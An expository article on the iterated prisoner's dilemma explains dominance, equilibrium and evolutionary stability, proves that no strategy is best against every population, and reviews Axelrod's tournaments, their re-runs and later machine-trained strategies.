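# Why optimal strategies can lose among many players: mixed populations and equilibrium selection in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

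## The iterated prisoner's dilemma and five meanings of "best"

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both are selfish than when neither is. Economists, biologists and philosophers use it to model situations in which cooperation would benefit everyone but doesn't happen. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly, and each can react to the other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the iterated game, won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, and it acquired a reputation as the right way to play. That reputation is misleading, because any strategy's success depends on the strategies it plays against, and one that comes first in one group can do badly in another.

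Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, usually get credit for the prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. In his story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge.

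Staying silent is cooperation (C) and confessing is defection (D). The table below shows the payoffs Axelrod used, where higher numbers are better. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the four payoffs T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, most researchers add the condition 2R > T + S. Here 2R is 6 and T + S is 5, so two players who always cooperate earn more (3 each per round) than two who take turns exploiting each other (an average of 2.5).

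If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do, or even know what the other wants. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had cooperated.

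### Repetition and the last round

Playing more than once changes the problem, because defecting now can lower a player's payoffs later. Whether it does depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

If both players know that a match lasts exactly ten rounds, they have no later rounds to influence when they reach round ten. They therefore face the one-shot game, and both defect. In round nine, they know that both will defect in round ten whatever they do now, so cooperating gains them nothing and both defect again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, leads two rational players to defect for the whole match and earn 10 each, instead of the 30 each they would earn by cooperating throughout.

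The logic is sound, but it requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. Each must also keep that belief despite contrary evidence, so that after nine rounds of unbroken cooperation, a player still expects the other to defect in the tenth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real people in long matches of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. A little doubt also breaks the argument in theory. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a rational player thinks there is some chance of facing tit-for-tat, the players can sustain cooperation until near the end.

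Most research avoids the difficulty by giving the match a fixed probability of continuing after every round. If that probability is 0.9, the expected length is 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten rounds. A player who has reached round 30 still has a 90 per cent chance of another round and still expects ten more, counting the present one. Unlike in a match of exactly ten rounds, no round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point. Even a known limit of 1,000 rounds would restore it, because both players would defect in round 1,000 and the argument would run backward from there. The mathematics is nearly the same if 0.9 is instead a discount factor on later payoffs.

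### Four strategies

A strategy for the iterated game is a rule that specifies a move for every possible history of play. Four simple strategies recur in the literature. Always cooperate (ALLC) and always defect (ALLD) ignore the history. Tit-for-tat (TFT) cooperates in the first round and copies the opponent's previous move in every later round. Grim cooperates until the opponent defects once, and then defects forever.

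García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, draw these rules as small machines. TFT and Grim each have a cooperating state and a defecting state, and both switch to defecting when the opponent defects. TFT switches back once the opponent cooperates, but Grim keeps defecting. So if an opponent defects only in round three, TFT defects only in round four, while Grim defects in every round from round four on.

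Here are the first five rounds of TFT against ALLD.

| Round | TFT plays | ALLD plays | TFT earns | ALLD earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | D | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | D | D | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 4 | 9 |

ALLD wins this five-round match against TFT 9 to 4. It gains its whole advantage in the first round, and the gap stays at 5 however long the match runs. But two TFT players would have cooperated throughout and earned 15 each, so ALLD scores less by winning this match than either of them would by tying.

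### Scores in a population

With a continuation probability of 0.9, round one always takes place and nine more rounds follow on average. TFT's expected score against ALLD is therefore 0 + 9 × 1 = 9, and ALLD's is 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. The same calculation gives the expected scores for every match among three of the strategies.

| Strategy | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 0 | 30 |
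| ALLD | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| TFT | 30 | 9 | 30 |

These results are fixed. What varies is how often a player meets each kind of opponent, and that depends on the population, meaning the strategies present and the share of each. If players meet at random, a strategy's score is its average match result, with each result counting in proportion to the share of that opponent. Suppose 20 per cent of a large population plays ALLC, 30 per cent ALLD and 50 per cent TFT. A TFT player's score is

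0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 30 = 23.7.

The same sum gives 21 for ALLC and 20 for ALLD. TFT has the highest score of the three, although it never outscores its opponent in a match.

Biologists and game theorists often let the scores change the population. In the replicator dynamics, the standard model of this kind, each strategy's next share is its present share multiplied by its score and divided by the population's average score, so strategies that score above the average grow in share and those below it shrink. The average in this population is 22.05, so after one generation TFT rises from 50 to about 54 per cent, while ALLC falls from 20 to about 19 and ALLD from 30 to about 27. Each strategy now faces a slightly different mix of opponents, so the scores have to be worked out again.

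The growth rule is an assumption suited to animals that leave offspring in proportion to their success. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak have argued that people are better described as switching strategies, and that rational people would switch only to the highest-scoring one, so only that strategy would grow. This would not change how TFT does in the first generation of the population above, but a second-place strategy could grow under the proportional rule and shrink under this one.

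### Five meanings of "best"

Since Axelrod's tournaments, researchers have proposed many strategies as improvements on tit-for-tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that it is not clear what such claims mean or how anyone could demonstrate them, since a strategy's success depends on which other strategies are present. Part of the trouble is that "best" has at least five meanings in this subject, and a strategy can be best in one sense but not in the others.

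The most demanding meaning of "best" is dominance, which means doing at least as well as every alternative whatever the others do. Defection is dominant in the one-shot game, but ALLD is not dominant in the iterated game because it earns 14 against a TFT player, while a cooperator earns 30.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent or population. This property is much weaker, and even ALLC can have it. In a population of only Grim players, no strategy earns more than ALLC's 30, because a single defection would end cooperation for good.

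Whether a strategy is a best response also depends on which strategies are available. TFT scored higher than the other two in the population described above, but a player who knew the mix could do better than 23.7. She would defect in round one. If her opponent also defected, she would know it was ALLD and keep defecting. Otherwise she would cooperate in round two. If her opponent cooperated in that round, it would have to be ALLC, and she would defect from then on. If it defected, it would be TFT, and she would go back to cooperating. This plan scores about 48 against ALLC, 10 against ALLD and 29 against TFT, which comes to 27.3 in this population.

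A third meaning of "best" is never being outscored by the opponent in a match. ALLD always meets this standard, because in each round it scores either 5 against 0 or 1 against 1. TFT can never win a match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it either draws or finishes 5 points behind. Yet ALLD had the lowest score in the population above and TFT had the highest. In a game where both players can gain together, beating each opponent often conflicts with collecting a large total.

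A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. ALLD against ALLD is an equilibrium because a player who cooperated in any round would get 0 instead of 1 in that round. TFT against TFT is also an equilibrium if the continuation probability is high enough. At 0.9, each player earns 30, while switching to ALLD would earn 14 and alternating between defection and cooperation would earn about 26. With these payoffs, the equilibrium holds whenever the continuation probability is at least two thirds. Below that, a player gains by alternating. John Nash noticed the corresponding result for Grim in the early 1950s, in his comments on a draft of Flood's report.

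So the same game has an equilibrium worth 10 to each player and another worth 30. The definition of equilibrium doesn't favor either, because it requires only that neither player can gain by switching strategy alone. ALLC is not part of any equilibrium. The best response to an ALLC player is to defect in every round, and an ALLC player facing constant defection would do better to defect too.

Finally, "best" can mean that a rare newcomer cannot spread under selection once nearly everyone in a population plays the strategy. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) describes the usual test, evolutionary stability. It adds a second requirement to the Nash condition: if a newcomer does as well against the residents as they do against each other, the residents must do better against the newcomer than it does against its own kind. TFT fails this test because TFT and ALLC each earn 30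 against either strategy, so selection does not remove a few unconditional cooperators from a population of TFT players.

ALLD does better on this test, at least if the only possible newcomers are ALLC and TFT. In a population of defectors, a resident earns 10, a rare TFT player earns about 9, and a rare ALLC player earns close to nothing. Both newcomers die out, and the defectors keep earning 10 each, a third of what each player would earn in a population of TFT players.

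## Why no strategy is best against every population

ALLD is not dominant in the iterated game. If the future matters enough, no strategy, however complicated, does at least as well as every alternative against every opponent. The proof uses only two opponents and one move.

### The proof

Suppose a player may be facing either ALLD or Grim. She has no history before the first round, so her strategy has to make the same first move in both cases.

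She should defect in round one if her opponent is ALLD, which defects whatever she does. Defecting throughout earns her 10 points over ten expected rounds, while cooperating in round one earns 0 there and at most 9 afterwards. But she should cooperate in round one if her opponent is Grim. Unbroken cooperation then earns 30 points, while defecting in round one earns 5 and at most 1 in each later round, for a total of at most 14. Whichever move she opens with, she scores less than she could have against one of these two opponents.

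Choosing the first move at random doesn't help. If she cooperates with probability p, her expected score is at most 10 − p against ALLD and at most 14 + 16p against Grim. To do her best, she needs p = 0 against ALLD and p = 1 against Grim.

How much the future has to matter follows from the Grim half of the argument. Write w for the continuation probability. Cooperating with Grim forever earns R/(1 − w), and defecting from the start earns T + wP/(1 − w). Cooperation earns more when

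w > (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5,

which means matches of more than two expected rounds. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, made this result his first proposition and proved it with the same two opponents, under the name "permanent retaliation" for Grim. Wang and Lin (2020), in *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD*, credit it to a 1981 article that Axelrod wrote with the biologist William Hamilton.

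The 0.5 threshold is specific to this pair of opponents. If a more unusual opponent replaces Grim, the proof works for any continuation probability w above 0.2. This opponent defects in round one, then cooperates forever if the player cooperated in that round and defects forever if she didn't. Cooperating once and then always defecting earns 5w/(1 − w) against this opponent, while defecting throughout earns 1/(1 − w), so cooperating first earns more whenever w is above 0.2. At 0.2 or below, later rounds carry so little weight that ALLD is a best response to every strategy.

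### Playing it safe

Axelrod points out that a chess player can plan on her opponent finding the most damaging move, but that this is a mistake in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests only partly conflict. A player who expects the worst expects constant defection, and the best response to that is ALLD. ALLD guarantees at least 10 points, and no strategy can guarantee more, since the opponent might also be ALLD. But it earns only 14 against TFT or Grim, where constant cooperation would earn 30.

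Never losing a match is a poor guide too. Wang and Lin call a strategy invincible if no opponent can get a higher average payoff per round than it does in an endless match. They find that, among strategies that look only at the previous round, the invincible ones are those that never cooperate after mutual defection, do not always cooperate after being exploited, and have probabilities of cooperating after being exploited and after exploiting the opponent that add up to no more than 1. ALLD, Grim and TFT all qualify, even though TFT can fall 5 points behind at the start, because that makes no difference to an endless average. But although ALLD and TFT are both invincible, ALLD averages 1 point a round against a TFT opponent, while TFT averages 3.

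Axelrod adds in a note that if players care only about their score relative to the opponent's, the game becomes zero-sum and ALLD is dominant. This is slightly too strong, because against the strange opponent described above, ALLD draws 10 to 10, while a player who cooperates once and then defects wins 45 to 5.

### Two populations, two winners

Changing the mix of opponents alone can change which strategy scores highest in a population. The table repeats the scores for ten expected rounds and adds the difference between TFT's and ALLD's scores.

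| Opponent | ALLC earns | ALLD earns | TFT earns | TFT minus ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 30 | 50 | 30 | −20 |
| ALLD | 0 | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| TFT | 30 | 14 | 30 | +16 |

Let x, y and z be the shares of ALLC, ALLD and TFT in the population. TFT's score minus ALLD's is then 16z − 20x − y, so TFT outscores ALLD exactly when

16z > 20x + y.

Whether TFT or ALLD scores higher depends mainly on the balance between TFT players and unconditional cooperators (ALLC). ALLD earns 20 points more than TFT against each ALLC player and 16 points less against each TFT player. Defectors hardly affect the comparison, because TFT earns only one point less than ALLD against each of them.

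Here are the scores in two populations.

| Population | ALLC | ALLD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% ALLC, 10% ALLD, 30% TFT | 27.0 | 35.2 | 27.9 |
| 20% ALLC, 20% ALLD, 60% TFT | 24.0 | 20.4 | 25.8 |

In the population with 60 per cent ALLC, 16z is 4.8 and 20x + y is 12.1, so ALLD beats TFT by 7.3 points. In the population with 60 per cent TFT, 16z is 9.6 and 20x + y is 4.2, so TFT beats ALLD by 5.4 points. ALLD falls from first place to last, although the second population contains twice as many defectors as the first.

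The two rows contain the same strategies in different proportions. If a TFT player moved from the second population to the first, her score would rise from 25.8 to 27.9 because she would meet fewer defectors. But she would lose first place, because defectors gain far more from the extra ALLC players than she does.

In the first population, TFT scores less than ALLD however long the match lasts. With n expected rounds, the condition for TFT to outscore ALLD becomes (2n − 4)z > 2nx + y, and no value of n satisfies it when x is larger than z, as it is here. As n grows, ALLD loses more to retaliation in each match against TFT, but it also gains more in each match against ALLC. In an endless match, ALLD would average 3.4 points a round in this population and TFT 2.8.

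The comparison also assumes that playing TFT carries no complexity cost. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) uses the same three strategies but subtracts a cost c from TFT's payoff, because a TFT player has to keep track of her opponent. The condition for TFT to beat ALLD then becomes 16z > 20x + y + c. TFT's lead over ALLC falls from 9y to 9y − c, so ALLC earns more than TFT when defectors are rare enough.

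### Identifying the opponent first

In some populations, a player can do better by working out which strategy her opponent is using and then playing the best response to it. The plan described earlier, which opens with a defection to tell ALLC, ALLD and TFT apart, scores 38.7 in the first population above and 29.2 in the second, more than any of those three strategies scores in either.

The plan works because she knows the list of possible opponents and none of them punishes a single defection for long. If Grim is added to the list, the plan fails badly. Grim cooperates in round one and defects in round two, just as TFT would, so she mistakes it for TFT and goes back to cooperating. Grim keeps defecting, and she ends the match with 5 points.

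She could revise the plan to give up if her opponent is still defecting in round three, which would bring her total against Grim to about 12.3. She still couldn't get back to 30, because nothing she does after the first defection will restart cooperation. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) derives the best replies to several fixed strategies and finds that the best reply to Grim is Grim.

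Watching for longer before testing doesn't help either. ALLC, TFT and Grim all cooperate for as long as their opponent does, so a player who has never defected can't tell them apart. She can learn which one she faces only by defecting. No matter when she first defects against Grim, she loses at least 16 points, counting from that round.

Whether the test is worth making also depends on the population. Suppose 20 per cent of players use ALLC, 20 per cent use ALLD, and the rest use either TFT or Grim. Compared with plain TFT, the revised plan gains 18.2 points in a match against ALLC and 1 point against ALLD, but it loses 0.7 against TFT and 17.7 against Grim. Plain TFT scores higher than the plan once Grim makes up a little more than 20 per cent of the population. A player who doesn't know Grim's share can't tell whether the test is worth making, and she would need to make it to learn that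 share.

DOWNING, an entry in Axelrod's first tournament, estimated how opponents responded to its moves and chose the most profitable course. Its starting estimates treated them as unresponsive, so it opened with two defections and finished tenth. Axelrod calculated that more optimistic starting estimates would have put it first. Exploring too little can also hurt a program. In simulations from *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, one learning program soon cooperated with TFT but explored too little to learn to cooperate with a harder variant, three-tit-for-tat. Another program explored more and learned to cooperate with it.

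### What learning can guarantee

In a very long match, a few bad rounds spent testing a partner barely affect the average if the damage is temporary. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example of permanent damage in a simpler game, where two players are trying to coordinate. The learner chooses between two actions and earns 2 if her partner matches her, 0 if he picks the other one, and 1 if he plays a third, safe action. One possible partner plays the first action until she departs from it, and then plays safe forever. Another does the same with the second action. If she knew which partner she had, she could earn 2 in every round. If she doesn't know, a wrong first move makes him play safe forever, so the best average she can expect against both partners is 1.5, which she gets by tossing a coin to choose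 an action and sticking with it.

Leaving out such unforgiving partners as unrealistic does not always solve the problem. Loftin and Oliehoek considered only partners whose long-run response to any fixed action is the same whatever happened earlier, so that no mistake is permanent. They proved that in some coordination games with three or more actions, every learning algorithm still averages less against some such partner than the best fixed action would have earned. This partner keeps lengthening the time that the learner must stay with one action before the partner's behaviour settles, so the learner never gets a reliable estimate of the partner's long-run response.

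A less contrived partner, one who uses fictitious play, can cause a similar delay. Fictitious play is a standard learning rule in which a player responds to the frequencies of all the other player's past moves. If the learner has played one action for 1,000 rounds, she must play the other action for more than 1,000 rounds before her partner switches, and she would conclude from a shorter test that switching doesn't work. These are coordination games, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to TFT, but it does show that excluding Grim is not enough to make identification reliable in general.

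Part of the difficulty is how a learner judges her past play. Axelrod compares it with deciding whether to carry an umbrella, except that clouds don't respond to that choice, while an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does respond to a defection. The usual measure in learning theory, external regret, compares what a player earned with what the best fixed action would have earned if her opponent had made the same moves. By that measure, a player who always defects against Grim has no regret, since defection was the better reply in every round. But she earned 14 and could have earned 30 by cooperating throughout. A learner whose average external regret goes to zero must end up defecting in almost every round of an iterated prisoner's dilemma, whoever she is playing.

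Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed policy regret instead, which takes into account how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative. The always-defecting player's policy regret against Grim is 16. Arora et al. proved that a learner who sees only the payoff of the action it took cannot guarantee that its average policy regret will fall to zero if the opponent's memory is unlimited. A learner can guarantee this if the opponent reacts only to a fixed number of recent moves, as TFT does by reacting to one. The guarantee doesn't cover Grim, because a defection in round 1 still determines what Grim does in round 1,000.

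*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) studies games in which the players' moves also change the situation they face next. It shows that even against an opponent with limited memory, low policy regret can require an impractical amount of experience if the learner has a very large set of policies to choose from. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still assumes limited memory, meaning that once the learner has repeated one policy for a fixed number of episodes, the opponent's response no longer depends on anything she did before. TFT satisfies this condition, but Grim does not.

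## How tit-for-tat won the tournaments, and what wins in other fields

In a round-robin tournament, every entry plays every other, so the field works like a population in which each entry has an equal share. Tit-for-tat (TFT) came first in both of Axelrod's tournaments, although it never outscored an opponent in their match.

### How TFT loses matches and tops the table

TFT can never win a match; it either draws or loses by 5 points. The gap between the scores is T − S = 5 times the difference between the two players' numbers of defections. TFT copies each of its opponent's defections in the next round, so it can't copy one made in the last round. It therefore loses if its opponent defects in the last round and draws otherwise.

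A player can lose far more by pursuing a small lead than the lead is worth. In the first tournament, Johann Joss entered a program that played like TFT, except that it defected about one time in ten when TFT would have cooperated. Against TFT, the first of these defections started alternating retaliation, and a second left both programs defecting for the rest of the match. Joss's program won by 230 points to 225, but each program would have earned 600 if both had cooperated for all 200 rounds.

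Programs like Joss's also did badly against each other. Joss's earned 224 points against a copy of itself and 236 against a program by Scott Feld that also defected first. Joss's program outscored twelve of its fourteen opponents but finished twelfth. TFT outscored none of its opponents, but it earned at least 595 points against every other program that never defected first.

### The first tournament

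*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the tournament as a "primer" on playing the iterated game well. Axelrod recruited mainly game theory experts, who submitted 14 programs, and he added RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, and the highest total score won. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat (TFT), was the simplest of the 14 and averaged 504 points a match. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.

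Eight of the programs were "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect, though two of them made an exception for the last two rounds. These eight took the first eight places. They all earned about 600 points in each match with one another, so their order depended on their scores against the other seven programs. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the score of every pairing. The table below adds up those scores for five of the nice programs. The last column leaves out the matches against the programs by Leslie Downing and Jim Graaskamp.

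| Program and final place | Against the eight nice programs | Against Downing | Against Graaskamp | Against the other five | Total | Total without Downing and Graaskamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT (1st) | 4,790 | 597 | 597 | 1,584 | 7,568 | 6,374 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi (2nd) | 4,793 | 601 | 310 | 1,803 | 7,507 | 6,596 |
| Nydegger (3rd) | 4,790 | 158 | 433 | 1,907 | 7,288 | 6,697 |
| Stein and Rapoport (6th) | 4,794 | 200 | 319 | 1,853 | 7,166 | 6,647 |
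| Friedman (7th) | 4,790 | 207 | 307 | 1,798 | 7,102 | 6,588 |

Axelrod called Downing's and Graaskamp's programs kingmakers because they largely determined the ranking of the nice programs. Without those two, TFT would have had the lowest score of the eight nice programs, and Rudy Nydegger's would have won. Removing only Graaskamp's would have given first place to Tideman and Chieruzzi's.

TFT did well against Downing's program because it forgave quickly. It answered the program's two opening defections with two of its own, then cooperated again as soon as the program had, and both finished with 597 points. James Friedman's entry, Grim, never forgives, and it earned 207 points against the same program.

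The same readiness to cooperate lost TFT points against RANDOM. RANDOM's moves don't depend on its opponent's, so the best reply is always to defect, which earns an average of 3 points per round. Grim defects for good after RANDOM's first defection, and it scored 598. TFT kept copying RANDOM's moves and scored 441.

### Changing the format, the criterion or the payoffs

Rapoport and his co-authors used the first tournament's scores to ask whether TFT would have won under other rules. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all. The winner of each group went on to a final round-robin. TFT won its group more often than any other program, 42 per cent of the time, but it won only 11 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent, and Stein and Rapoport's won 25 per cent.

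These results depend heavily on the last two rounds of each match. The two programs that overtook TFT are the two that defected at the end. Against TFT, each cooperated for 198 rounds and then defected twice, and the match ended 600 to 595. Cooperating to the end would also have earned them 600, so the late defections didn't raise their own scores, but they lowered TFT's by 5. In a final between nice programs, a few points can decide the winner. In one final that Rapoport and colleagues describe, Stein and Rapoport's program beat TFT and Nydegger's by a single point, with a total of about 1,796. A program can use this tactic only if it knows when the match will end, so TFT's poor record in the two-stage format is due in good part to the fixed length of 200 rounds.

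A second change was to rank the programs by matches won, as chess and football tournaments do. TFT then comes last, and Joss's program comes first with twelve wins, although the paper's text credits those wins to Feld's. Across all 15 programs, the rankings by wins and by points are almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.10). Rapoport et al. take this as evidence that Axelrod's conclusion depended on how he measured success. They are right, but counting wins also changes the game by giving players little reason to cooperate, and Axelrod wanted to study cooperation.

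Their third point is that TFT might not win with different payoffs, such as T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200. With these payoffs, the most that TFT can fall behind in a match rises from 5 points to 400, while 200 rounds of mutual cooperation give each player only 200 points. They did not run a tournament to test this conjecture, but they cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

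### The second tournament

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports a second tournament, whose entrants had received a detailed analysis of the first. Axelrod received 62 programs, some from readers of computer hobbyist magazines, and RANDOM brought the field to 63. The payoffs stayed the same, but entrants no longer knew how long a match would last, because the rules gave each round a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. He published four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds) and an average of 151, which makes the fifth 156. Rapoport entered TFT again, and it won for the second time.

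Axelrod then ran an ecological simulation, described in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He gave the programs equal shares of a population and let the shares change under the replicator dynamics for 1,000 generations. Paul Harrington's program had come eighth in the tournament and was the only one in the top fifteen that was not nice. It grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those programs became scarce, Harrington's declined too. TFT had the largest share at the end.

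The simulation tested TFT against many different mixes of opponents, but they all came from the same 63 programs, so no new strategy could enter. Axelrod's earlier results had also shaped the starting field.

### Running the second tournament again

Only the second tournament's code survives. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran programs running on modern computers with minimal changes, then repeated the whole tournament 25,000 times using the five original match lengths.

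TFT had the highest average score, 2.878 points a round. Otto Borufsen's entry, k42r, came second with 2.861, less than 3 points behind over a match of average length. Some of the programs make random choices, so the winner varied from one run to the next. TFT won 63 per cent of the runs, k42r won 31 per cent, and seven other programs shared the rest. Axelrod ran his tournament once, and with different random numbers he would have had more than a one-in-three chance of announcing a different winner.

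Borufsen's program, k42r, resembles TFT but has extra rules for escaping from mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds, it also checks how often its opponent has cooperated and switches to defection if the opponent looks random or highly uncooperative. These rules gave it little advantage in the original field, where it came third. But small changes in the conditions can change the winner. When Knight and colleagues added a 1 per cent chance of error to each move, k42r finished above TFT, though neither came first.

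The largest discrepancy with Axelrod's results involves the runner-up, a program by Danny Champion. It counts how often its opponent has cooperated, but the surviving code never resets the count to zero at the start of a match, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. When Knight and his co-authors corrected the error, the program finished twelfth instead of second. They could not tell whether the error had affected the 1980 results, since Axelrod may have run each match separately. In all, 40 of the 63 programs changed rank, most by no more than three places.

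In the re-run, programs cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves on average, and only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. Knight et al. attribute this to the publicity from the first tournament. Many entrants already knew that TFT had won, so they designed programs that resembled it or would cooperate with programs like it. TFT's second victory is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if the entrants had never heard of the first.

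The 63 programs may also have tested fewer abilities than their number suggests. Axelrod found that a program's scores against just five opponents accounted for 97.9 per cent of the variation in overall scores in the original results. In the re-run, the figure was 95.7 per cent.

### Adding new opponents

Next, Knight and his team added strategies from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for the iterated game with 209 strategies that were not in the original field. They added each one alone, then every possible pair, trio and group of four, for a total of nearly 79 million tournaments. The table shows how often each kind of entry won.

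| Strategies added | TFT won | k42r won | A newcomer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 72% | 27% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 75% | 22% | 1.8% |

Knight et al. describe the 85 per cent as an increase on TFT's original record, but comparing it with the original 63 per cent is misleading because the two figures seem to measure different things. The 63 per cent is based on individual runs, each affected by chance. The figures in the table appear to come from scores averaged over 250 repetitions, with one winner for each group of newcomers. TFT was already first in the original field on average scores, so a more natural reading is that it lost first place in 32 of 209 cases when one strategy was added. Knight et al. do not explain why TFT recovers when the number of newcomers rises from three to four.

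Newcomers rarely won these tournaments, but they could change the winner. TFT lost 32 of the tournaments with one newcomer, and k42r won 31 of those. The newcomer acted as a kingmaker, much as Graaskamp's program had in the first tournament.

Adding the strategies from a 2012 tournament by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had a larger effect, dropping TFT to fourth. Strategies that sometimes forgive a defection came first and third, and k42r came second. The average cooperation rate was still about 73 per cent.

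The team then combined all 209 library strategies with Axelrod's 63 programs, for a field of 272. The average cooperation rate fell to about 63 per cent. The best of Axelrod's programs, k42r, came 16th, so TFT finished lower. Eleven of the top fifteen strategies were trained by computer. The other four were designed by humans, and three of those were elaborations of TFT. Two were versions of Gradual, which answers the opponent's first defection with one defection, the second with two, and so on. After each punishment, it cooperates twice. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* explains that there are two versions because the strategy's inventors later described it differently.

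### How the trained strategies learned to win

The trained strategies come from *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). The most successful of them is a lookup table called EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2, which also won the tournament of 272. It chooses each move based on six earlier moves: the opponent's first two, the opponent's last two and its own last two. Each of these can be C or D, so the table specifies a move for each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations.

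An evolutionary algorithm chose those 64 entries. It started with 40 candidates, played each of them many times against a pool of library strategies and kept the ten with the best scores. It then made new candidates by combining and randomly altering those ten, and repeated the process for up to 500 generations. Harper and colleagues used the same method to train small neural networks, as well as finite-state machines that are larger versions of the two-state machines representing TFT and Grim. They used a related search method, particle swarm optimisation, for lookup tables that give probabilities instead of fixed moves.

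They then ran a tournament with 176 strategies and 200 rounds a match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The eleven strategies with the highest median scores had all been trained. TFT never won. EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 averaged 2.955 points a round and never finished below eighth.

The trained strategies partly support Axelrod's advice, since the top performers never defected first and cooperated fully with one another. Their extra points came from opponents they could exploit. TFT can't exploit such opponents unless they defect, because it returns every cooperative move. The trained strategies also didn't succeed by beating most of their opponents. The lookup table outscored about 48 of its 175 opponents, while ALLD outscored about 162 but didn't come near the top by points.

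The main reservation is that the trained strategies competed largely against opponents they had trained on, so the training had in effect already searched for good replies to much of the field. Some opponents were new, because Harper and his co-authors had trained most of the strategies on an earlier version of the library that lacked several later entries. But they warn that the best settings for a strategy depend on the pool of opponents. A search can therefore find a strategy much better than TFT for a particular large field, as it did here, but the results are weaker evidence of how well that strategy would do in an unfamiliar one.

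### Thousands of random fields

Varying the field at random makes the results less dependent on one choice of opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, did this with 195 strategies from the same library. For each trial, they picked between 3 and 195 of them and a match length of up to 200 rounds. They ran four tournaments with those entrants: a standard one, one with random errors, one with a fixed chance of ending after each round, and one with both. Their data set contains 45,686 tournaments.

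The study ranked strategies on a scale from 0 (first place) to 1 (last place) so that results from fields of different sizes could be compared. In the standard tournaments, the best trained strategies had median ranks of about 0.01, and ten of the top fifteen strategies were trained. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, gives TFT's median rank as 0.34, which means that about a third of the entrants finished above it in a typical field.

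No strategy did well in every type of tournament. In the 2020 analysis, no strategy had a median rank better than 0.29 across the whole data set, although noise reversed most moves in some of those tournaments. Match length also affected the rankings. ALLD had the second-best median rank in tournaments where the chance of ending after each round could be anything from 0 to 1. Half of those tournaments had an average match length of less than two rounds, and in matches that short, defecting scores higher than cooperating even against Grim. When Glynatsi and Knight looked only at tournaments with an average length of more than ten rounds, ALLD dropped out of the top fifteen.

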